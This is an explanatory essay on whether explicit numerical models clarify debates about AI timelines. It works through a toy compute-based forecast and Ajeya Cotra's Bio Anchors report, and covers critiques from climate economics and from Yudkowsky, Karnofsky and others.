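# Do Explicit Numbers Expose Hidden Assumptions in Debates about AI?

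## What the dispute is about, and how a written-out forecast works

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when AI systems will match people at most intellectual work, how fast the systems will improve after that, and how likely AI development is to end in catastrophe. There are few similar past events to count, so forecasters have to reason towards an answer. Some do this in prose, while others write an explicit model, which states quantities and rules for combining them so that other people can rerun the forecast with different inputs. For example, the 2020 report Bio Anchors derived a date for advanced AI from estimates of the computation in a human brain.

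People who build such models hold that numbers expose hidden assumptions, so critics can find the weak ones and attack them. Their opponents answer that most of the inputs are guesses, and that equations and simulations make guesses look official without adding evidence. Economists have had much the same dispute over climate policy, and some of the clearest statements on both sides come from outside AI.

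### A forecast small enough to do by hand

Suppose someone claims that AI will match human researchers once developers can train it with a million times more effective compute than they use today. Effective compute is the amount of computation that goes into training a system, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer who doubles the hardware and also finds a method twice as efficient has four times as much of it. Suppose too that effective compute doubles every year. A million is just under twenty doublings, so the wait is about 20 years. If effective compute quadruples every year, the wait is about 10. In general:

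years = log(requirement) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This is a timeline, the field's term for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The example is invented, but the much larger models that researchers publish have the same kinds of parts.

The million and the growth factor are parameters, numbers that the model needs as inputs and that somebody has to measure or guess. Changing them to see how far each one moves the result is sensitivity analysis:

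| Requirement | Years at 2x growth | Years at 4x growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 times | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 million times | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 million times | 23.3 | 11.6 |

Overestimating the requirement tenfold adds only 3.3 years to the forecast if growth is 2x a year, or 1.7 years if it is 4x. Mistaking 4x growth for 2x adds ten years, so anyone who wants to improve this forecast has good reason to study the growth rate. Most people would probably have expected the requirement to matter more, since "a million times" sounds like a wild guess and the growth rate sounds like a detail.

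A forecaster who doesn't want to commit to single figures can run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. If the requirement is between ten thousand and a hundred million times, and growth is between 2x and 4x, with even odds along a logarithmic scale, the median result is about 13 years, and eight runs in ten land between 9 and 19. That looks more modest than a flat "20 years", but it still depends on the ranges someone chose for the inputs.

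The model also rests on structural assumptions, which are decisions about which steps exist, how they combine or which curve to use. Changing the parameters doesn't test these. The formula above, for example, assumes steady growth. If effective compute instead doubles twice in the first year (the same 4x as before), and the number of doublings then falls by a tenth each year, to 1.8, then 1.62, the doublings add up to only 20 over all future time. A millionfold increase then takes 54 years instead of 10. If the first year has only one doubling, growth levels off at about a thousand times the starting level and never reaches a million. The simulation could not have produced either result, because every run assumed steady growth, which kept the longest possible wait to 27 years.

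The calculation also doesn't test whether "a million times" means anything. Perhaps today's systems lack something that more computation won't supply. In that case the figure could be meaningless, but we could still take its logarithm and complete the calculation.

Two readers can accept every line of the arithmetic and still disagree because they started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. Suppose both readers think a calculation like this one is three times as likely to turn up in a world where such AI arrives within 20 years as in a world where it doesn't. The reader who began at 10 percent should end at 25 percent, and the reader who began at 50 percent should end at 75 percent. To get any closer, they need a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. Whether more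 computation would be enough at all is a good candidate, unlike whether the requirement is one million or ten million, but the readers may notice it only when they see that the formula doesn't include it.

### The argument for writing it down

The general case for explicit numbers goes roughly like this:

- Anyone who forecasts already relies on some model of how things will go, if only in their head.
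- Nobody, the forecaster included, can check an unwritten model for consistency, find out which inputs drive it, or swap one input for another.
- People can do all of that with a written one.
- So people who are going to argue over forecasts do better to argue over written ones.

Joshua Epstein argues in *Why Model?* (2008) that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, so the only choice is whether that model is explicit or implicit.

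Explicit numbers can be useful even if they are poor, as long as they are better than what people would use instead. Scott Alexander made that case in a 2013 essay on made-up statistics, on his blog Slate Star Codex. His best example is a doctor interpreting a mammogram. In the usual version, 1 percent of the women tested have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false positive for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8 percent chance of cancer, but most doctors guess about 80 percent. A doctor who forgot how common the disease is and put it at 10 percent instead of 1 percent would calculate a 48 percent chance. That is a bad estimate, but it is much closer to the correct answer than the usual guess.

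Alexander didn't propose that people simply obey the result. He wanted a second opinion, from a process that has no common sense but doesn't share the biases of intuition either. He also warned that people can reason their way, by the same arithmetic, into giving everything they own to a cult. (A large enough promised reward outweighs any small probability.)

The pseudonymous blogger titotal replies in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that made-up numbers do the least harm where common sense limits the error. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is between about ten thousand and a billion. Common sense sets no such lower limit on the probability of human extinction, so an estimate of it can be wrong by any amount.

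In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell accepted about half of the argument. "Sequence thinking" means reasoning through a single model, making a best guess on each question and accepting whatever follows. "Cluster thinking" means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any that is poorly supported. GiveWell considered sequence thinking better for discussion, because it makes assumptions visible, but worse for deciding what to do. So a person can consistently value a model for discussion and still refuse to act on its output.

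### What the critics object to

People who complain of false precision may mean that the inputs are arbitrary, that the structure is wrong, or that the numbers mislead the audience. They often mean all three, but each charge needs different evidence, and better inputs won't fix a wrong equation.

The economist Robert Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, raised all of these objections to integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. The US government has used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus had put that cost at $11, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200. The main reason for the gap was the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits for each year of delay. A hundred dollars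 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today at 5 percent, and as $37 at 1 percent. Economists have no agreed way to pick the rate, so a modeler who favors a strict or lax climate policy can pick a rate that supports it. Pindyck thought modelers could reach almost any conclusion because they were free to choose the inputs and equations. A modeler can bias the result unintentionally, by rechecking the inputs whenever the answer looks absurd and stopping when it looks sensible.

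The same episode also supports the case for explicit numbers, though. Two famous economists' estimates differed by a factor of about twenty, and their colleagues could say where most of the gap came from. That would have been much harder if the two had argued in essays without numbers.

Inputs taken from surveys can be less reliable than any discount rate. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute that titotal cites, college graduates gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, so changing how the researchers asked the question lowered the estimate by a factor of 750,000.

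On structure, Pindyck criticized the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output. Nordhaus's version uses the square of the temperature rise, but Pindyck pointed out that the cube would be just as defensible. If we leave out the formula's linear term for simplicity and tune both versions to a 2 percent loss at 3 degrees of warming, then at 6 degrees the square gives a loss of 7.5 percent and the cube gives 14 percent. Economists have no data on a world that much warmer, so they can't tell which curve, if either, is right. Some developers hoped to deal with this by Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck answered that we learn nothing from random draws for the parameters of an arbitrary equation. He seems right, because every draw goes through the same equation, as in the invented forecast.

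A forecast that multiplies a chain of steps can be far too high if one step is badly overestimated or left out. GiveWell's example is a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent, so the product has to lie between 0.1 and 11 percent. If the correct probability for just one condition were one in a hundred thousand, the product would be about one in a million at best. The forecast could be just as far off if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely.

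Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also give too low an estimate. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, called this an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that people lean towards middling probabilities for each stage and forget that a candidate who has survived four stages must be stronger than they had thought, which raises the odds of surviving the fifth. With enough stages, these errors make any event look nearly impossible. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had cited as a worse example, replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account, and asked for more examples before anyone called the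 method a fallacy. That seems fair. Yudkowsky could diagnose Silver's mistake only because Silver had published the six stages.

Even a sound model can mislead readers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that people treat a quantified risk as better founded than a verbal one even when the number is only a guess. In their subtitle, they describe this as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A commenter under the Slate Star Codex essay described how this might happen in conversation. A listener who hears that there is "a fairly small chance" a computer will break down understands that the speaker hasn't looked into it, but if the speaker gives the chance as 0.05, the listener may imagine that the figure came from a technical manual.

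Experiments give the worry some support. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. The equation raised the abstract's rating by an average of 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, but there was none among those trained in mathematics, science or technology. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people had to trade one attribute against another in decisions about hiring, donations or policy. Participants tended to favor the option that was better on the attribute given as a number.

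But the most direct test of the charge that percentages create an illusion of rigor found evidence against it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, short fictional cases such as a plan to rescue hostages. Some read the analysts' odds in words and others in percentages. If the charge were right, those who read percentages should have been more willing to act. In one group of 199 officials, they were more cautious: average support for the rescue was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.3 with words, and support for waiting for more information was 4.1, against 3.1. A larger online sample was also more cautious with percentages. In the other group of officials, the overall difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. Friedman and colleagues did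 find that numbers harmed the people producing estimates. Those who had to answer in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the harm was greatest among the worst estimators.

These results don't quite contradict each other, because a reader can overrate a number, and give too little weight to things nobody has counted, without acting hastily. The officials saw a few percentages in a short story rather than a simulation with dozens of parameters, so it's hard to know how far the result applies to a minister or a journalist looking at a large model.

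Pindyck scorned models that were too large and too poorly documented for an outsider to find the opinion inside them, but he didn't want economists to go back to prose. In response to the argument that experts carry a model in their heads anyway and had better make it explicit, he proposed a much smaller model. Experts would estimate the chances of catastrophic losses, for example 20 percent for a 10 percent fall in output, 10 percent for a 30 percent fall, and 5 percent for a 50 percent fall. The economist would then calculate what avoiding those losses would be worth today and divide that by the cut in emissions needed to avoid them. A reader can work out the expected loss without a computer (it is 7.5 percent of output) and can dispute any of the six numbers.

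### Four questions for a published forecast

Whether outsiders can find it is something to check model by model. A published forecast leaves a trail of replies and revisions, and the same four questions apply to each:

- Did the numbers reveal an assumption that readers of a prose version would probably have missed?
- Did a critic use it, for example by rerunning the model with another input, or by showing that one of its curves doesn't fit the data?
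- Did anyone change a model or a view as a result? An author can concede a parameter and keep the forecast.
- Did the figure circulate without its assumptions? For the invented forecast, that would mean a headline about human-level AI in ten years, over an article that mentions neither the million nor the steady growth.

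## Bio Anchors: a date for advanced AI computed from the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. She wrote the report as a draft for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and it did not represent the organization's official view. It has the same basic form as the invented forecast with the millionfold requirement, but Cotra needed a basis for the requirement, so she derived six possible requirements from biology and gave each a probability.

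Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3. To qualify, a system trained in 2020 would have had to double the economy by about 2024. She thought AI could do this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering so well that some other transformative technology arrived within a few years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defined TAI more loosely in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, as AI that brings about a "qualitatively different future".

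The forecast has four components:

- the computation that training a transformative system would take with the algorithms of 2020
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount
- the price of computation
- the money a developer would spend on a single training run

*Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says this approach treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress, which is a structural assumption.

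### Brains, networks and horizons

Cotra measured training by the amount of computation it used, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros).

Most of the anchors start from the speed of the brain. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each one fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. To turn that into FLOP, somebody has to decide how much arithmetic one firing is worth. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She judged that the network designs of 2020 were somewhat worse than evolution's, so she allowed a transformative system ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP per second. If it resembled the large networks of the time, it would have about 3 × 10^14 network parameters, the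 adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. (These have nothing to do with the parameters of a forecast.)

For four of the six anchors, she then used this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 100 billion subjective seconds at human reading speed. Cotra estimated the number of data points from existing networks, where it grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

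The quantity "subjective seconds per data point" is what Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is the time for which a system has to work before anyone can tell whether it is doing better or worse. A network that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately, so its horizon is about a second. If a system spends three subjective years writing a novel and then gets a single verdict from a human reader, its horizon is three years, and each data point takes about a hundred million times as much computation. (The testing organization METR later used "time horizon" for something else, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete.)

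Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative system would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need feedback on the same scale. But trainers can shorten the horizon by rewarding behavior they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Skills learned over short periods may also be enough for longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes.

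One of Cotra's side calculations shows how sensitive the horizon is to a choice that looks minor. Suppose some share of the training data teaches skills with a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder teaches skills with a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 20 percent, the average horizon is 4.4 years, but with a share of 80 percent it is 15 minutes. Cotra reported that different intuitions about how such a mixture would average out seemed to be an important source of disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to. Few of them would probably have found that source by arguing about whether AI would take 20 years or 50.

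### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity from which Cotra estimated the computation for training. She gave each a probability distribution, usually many orders of magnitude wide, and a weight, her probability that this anchor describes the smallest sufficient training run. From the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
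| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a system with as many network parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
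| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement larger than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Some later accounts, such as Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describe four anchors because they count the three neural-network rows as one.

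The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra doubted that this would be enough, because AlphaStar had needed 10,000 human lifetimes of StarCraft and because babies may be born with knowledge that an AI system would have to learn. She multiplied the figure by a thousand, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary.

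She also reasoned that if a small training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. For every anchor, she therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This eliminated about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10 percent, and the other distributions hardly changed.

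The three neural-network anchors differ only in their horizons. The short horizon ranges from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium extends to about a week and a half, and the long extends to 32 years. Cotra called the long-horizon version a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, because it uses ordinary assumptions about networks and allows for no shortcuts in training. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought it highly plausible that shortcuts would shorten a horizon of months to hours or days.

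The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution selected among genomes and never specified the brain synapse by synapse. A human genome contains only about 750 million bytes, so Cotra reduced the number of network parameters to 750 million, which meant that training needed far fewer data points. She kept the brain-like speed and a horizon of years.

Cotra tested the genome anchor on a smaller problem, an AI that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a system between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. By her ordinary formula, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had managed it. If the genome set the number of data points, training would cost only two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried various approaches without success, and Cotra counted that as substantial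 evidence against the genome anchor. This test required a cost estimate, which a verbal comparison between genomes and neural networks would not have given her.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation in all the animals alive at a typical moment. She assumed 10^21 animals, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, or 10,000 FLOP per second. That makes 10^25 FLOP every second and 10^41 in total. She expected researchers to search more efficiently than evolution, for example by using smaller populations, but she did not lower her median estimate. She had left out some things that might raise the total, such as the evolution of the cells that came before neurons, and she called leaving the figure alone "an easy fudge" to make up for them.

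Cotra gave the last 10 percent to the possibility that even this wouldn't be enough, in which case her calculation has no transformative AI before 2100. She could imagine someone defending 25 percent, but not 50.

### From a requirement to a probability for each year

If we add up the anchors' weights, starting with the one that requires the least computation, the total is 35 percent after the genome anchor and 65 percent after the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is somewhere around 10^34 FLOP. In 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, a training run of that size would have cost a hundred quadrillion dollars, more than a thousand times the world's annual output. In the forecast, better algorithms, cheaper computation and larger budgets have to close the gap.

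To estimate progress in algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. The best one from 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that this was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a system that nobody has built. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and limited the total gain to between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. Over twenty years, halving every 16 months would reduce a requirement about 33,000 times, while halving every two years would reduce it about 1,000 times.

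She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Prices had fallen more slowly than that in the years before 2020, but faster over the longer run.

Cotra's spending forecast started from a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. As Hadshar explains, Cotra then considered how much a large technology company could raise. Such companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values close to $1 trillion, so by 2040 one of them might put hundreds of billions into building transformative AI. Allowing for other costs, she expected about $100 billion to go on the final training run. On this forecast, spending doubles roughly every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest national economy, a share she took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. After that, it grows by only 3 percent a year.

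In the calculation for 2040, the price of computation has halved eight times, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30. Better algorithms have reduced the median medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31, which is still roughly ten times what $100 billion buys. The median short-horizon requirement only has to fall from 10^31 by a factor of four, which takes about six years at Cotra's rate for that anchor. A company in 2040 can therefore afford a typical short-horizon run but not a typical medium-horizon one. The full model uses whole distributions instead of medians. For each year, it adds up the probability that the requirement is no larger than the biggest run anyone can afford.

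The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. These are really the probabilities that enough computation will be affordable, and someone would still have to train the AI. Cotra's own forecast, which adjusted the model's output by judgment, was similar, with a median of 2050.

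The probability rises quickly at first and slowly later. While prices, algorithms and budgets all improve at the rates in the 2040 example, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by only about 2.4 years. Once spending has hit its ceiling and algorithms have stopped improving, the same increase delays it by about 7.5 years. This helps explain why the forecast takes 21 years to go from 10 to 50 percent, but another 48 to get close to 80.

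### Which inputs Cotra measured, extrapolated or guessed

| Basis | Inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Measured | The size of the genome, the price of computation in 2020, the progress of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 |
| Extrapolated | The data that a brain-sized network would need, the price of computation up to 2100, the growth of spending after 2025 |
| Guessed | The weights, the horizons, the tenfold and thousandfold adjustments to the brain figures, the slower rate of algorithmic progress and its limits |

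Some inputs don't fit neatly into one row. Biologists can count synapses and record how often they fire, but the number of FLOP per firing is a judgment. The extrapolations also differ in how far they go beyond the data. Cotra applied a rule from existing networks to one about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For prices, she extended a few decades of data by another eight decades.

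Guesses matter most in estimating the requirement. The medians in the anchor table range from 10^28 to 10^41, and Cotra had no measurement in 2020 that could settle how to divide her probability among them. She acknowledged that the choice of weights depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### What Cotra disclosed, and her revision in 2022

Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three components. She saw "massive room for judgment" in how much to slow down the trend from image classification, and expected many readers to change her assumption. Hadshar also quotes her comments on hardware prices. Cotra knew the semiconductor industry regularly produced detailed forecasts, but she had read none of them and had interviewed no hardware experts. She thought her price forecast was the estimate most likely to contain a mistake that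 someone could already identify.

She released the report with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she said that she had concentrated on the structure and that the estimates were "very much in flux". The report opens with a request not to share it widely in forms that lose the detail, such as posting only the main charts on Facebook or Twitter.

Readers who disagree with Cotra's inputs can substitute their own, because she published the code for the requirement distributions and a template spreadsheet. In the spreadsheet they can set the weights, the price of computation, the growth of spending and the halving time for each anchor, and get a new probability for every year. Cotra's own conservative inputs gave a median date of 2090, her best guesses 2050 and her aggressive inputs 2040. The corresponding probabilities for 2036 were 2, 18 and 45 percent, according to *Red teaming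 Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

Hadshar later ran the spreadsheet with figures from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. She kept Cotra's anchors and weights but replaced the inputs for prices, spending and algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent, and the median moved to around 2090. Most of the change came from prices and spending, especially spending, which the superforecasters expected to grow much more slowly, doubling every 8.4 years. Hadshar could identify exactly which inputs differed between the two forecasts, but the superforecasters had never endorsed the anchors, and their own forecasts for transformative AI were even later.

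In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 35 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60 percent chance by 2050. This was a personal forecast rather than a new output from the spreadsheet, and Epoch AI lists it under judgment-based forecasts, separately from the 2020 model.

Her most important reason was that she now thought AI could be transformative with fewer abilities. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build the rest. She expected programming to be easier to teach with short horizons, and no longer thought the first transformative systems had to learn new skills as efficiently as people. She also gave significant weight to an anchor she had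 not listed separately before, a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

One correction was to an input that Cotra had measured, the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had underestimated it by a factor of nearly ten. Newer chips were better than her reference chip, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers were using their chips more efficiently than she had assumed. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, an error of that size equals about eight years of falling prices.

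Other changes were to the model's structure. Cotra had extended the trends in hardware and algorithms without considering whether early AI systems would attract more investment or speed up research themselves. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, set out to model these effects. But Cotra also found a few reasons to expect later dates, such as a fall in technology stocks that had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 look less likely.

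She expected the new numbers to be volatile as well, and described pressures to revise them both too little and too much. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most people around her already expected transformative AI soon, and she rarely heard anyone argue that her timelines were too short, which could have pushed her to move too far.

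## Bio Anchors: the objections, and how they look in 2026

Cotra expected readers to dispute her inputs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that better inputs couldn't fix the forecast, because the amount of computation in a brain doesn't determine when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The essay is a dialogue between him and a series of forecasters, some real and some invented.

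### Why the brain might be the wrong place to start

The first forecaster, the roboticist Hans Moravec, used the workings of the retina to estimate in 1988 that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He extended the trend in computing power, found that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected AI to match people at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, so his hardware forecast was accurate, but AI did not match people then. Allowing for a mistake in the brain estimate would not have made his AI forecast right, because at the rate computing power was growing, even a thousandfold error moved the date by only about ten years.

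Yudkowsky thought Moravec had graphed only one of the things that mattered, which was how much computing power people have. Forecasters can't easily plot how much people know about building minds, and they don't know how much computing power building one would take at each level of knowledge. People who understood intelligence very well might build it with far less computation than a brain uses, while people who understood almost nothing might have to rerun evolution.

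Yudkowsky made the same point about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction sounds silly because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He thought that brains and AI systems would use computation just as differently, and that predicting AGI from the brain's computation sounds reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

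Later forecasters tried to correct Moravec by counting something else. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation in all the brains that evolution had produced on the way to humans, and got roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky says he found the figure absurdly high at the time. He reasoned that it was an estimate for a method that requires no understanding of minds, so researchers were bound to find one that needed less computation. They did, with gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. He hadn't foreseen gradient descent in particular, only that the computation needed would fall as knowledge grew.

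He expected the same to happen to Cotra's calculation. She had replaced the count of evolution's operations with the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, but developers look for the most efficient method they can find. He thought that if they built AGI in 2040, they would use a method nobody knew in 2021 rather than run trillions of training steps on a network with 300 trillion parameters.

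This argument has a gap, and Yudkowsky pointed it out himself, through the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. If nobody knows the route to AGI, it might need more computation than Cotra estimated as well as less, so it's unclear how he could say her date was too late. He granted that the objection had some merit and split his claim in two. He held that the calculation is very weak evidence about the date and, separately, that 2050 was too late given his own view of the field. Only the second claim is a forecast, and it doesn't follow from the first.

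His forecast also gave no year. He declined to name a median because he feared that any probability he stated would be worse than his intuitions, though he admitted that he acted like someone whose median was well before 2050. The closest he came to a number was offering the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet on 2030, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious.

One passage of the dialogue did test an input, Cotra's assumption that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky applied that rate to earlier years. It implied that researchers using only pre-2017 techniques could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. It also implied that researchers using 2006 techniques could have built a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo.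 He thought both implications were plainly false. If he was right, either Cotra's rate was much too slow or no single rate could describe how algorithms had improved.

He also gave Cotra little credit for her caveats. He expected the alternative calculations in her long report to make readers trust it more, when he thought the honest conclusion was to throw the estimate away.

### Karnofsky's rough upper bound

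In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His later *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) explains why.

If training a brain-sized network at enormous expense would work, then a company that can afford to do it has at least one route to transformative AI. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, the AI comes sooner. An unforeseen method therefore doesn't undermine the calculation, so long as we read the result as a rough upper bound on the date. Karnofsky quoted passages in which Cotra had said much the same. She expected her model to give too high a probability for a year as close as 2025, when missing data or unfinished testing could cause delays, and too low a probability for 2075, by which time someone would probably have found another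 path.

But Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate rather than an upper bound, because she thought several other considerations pushed the opposite way. She made that adjustment by judgment, outside the spreadsheet, and admitted that a more transparent analysis would have handled the considerations one by one. So the spreadsheet had no parameter that readers could use to check whether 2052 was a middle guess or a late one.

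Karnofsky took the comparison with 20 watts seriously. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI systems improved steadily as they used more of it, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and if their power use were now coming within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's. He thought something like this was true of computation. I think this is the best part of his reply, because it replaces the question of whether brains and AI systems are "similar" with a list of things we could look up.

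Karnofsky was less convincing about Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was around 2060, and by that standard he found the forecast impressively good. He was comparing it with the ordinary intuition that nothing of the kind is remotely near. The forecast does beat that intuition, but if Karnofsky's median is right, it was still 40 to 50 years too early.

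They also argued about "Platt's law", the writer Charles Platt's half-joking observation that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report fits the law, with a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky joked that he now knew which adjustable parameters had produced it. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less after interpreting the same report. That is a fair defense against the charge that the method always produces thirty years, but it also means that people who had read the report closely still differed by at least 25 years.

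Both Yudkowsky and Karnofsky clearly stated their underlying disagreement, which was about whether something like the language models of the time would work at all if scaled up to the size of a brain. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level expected of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design not too far from GPT was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Events have favored Karnofsky's view. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander reports that the scaling laws, the regularities by which networks improve with more computation, have mostly held. Developers have changed their training methods since 2021, so nobody has run exactly the experiment Yudkowsky described, but AI systems of the same broad kind have gone far past GPT-4.

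A commenter under Karnofsky's reply raised a different structural problem. The model treats computation as the bottleneck, but a training run also needs suitable data or practice environments, which Cotra had discussed only briefly. The commenter saw language models as a lucky case because so much text already existed. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation for one run could spend a tenth as much to have 2,000 trained professionals, at $100,000 a year each, build data and environments for five years. The company could therefore afford the work, but the professionals might not know what to build.

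### Too few inputs doing the work, and too little doubt about them

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made the narrower complaint, as Alexander recounts it, that the elaborate model added little to its assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but here it stands for the steady fall in the price of computation. If the price falls for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of computation the model requires, even enough to replay animal evolution.

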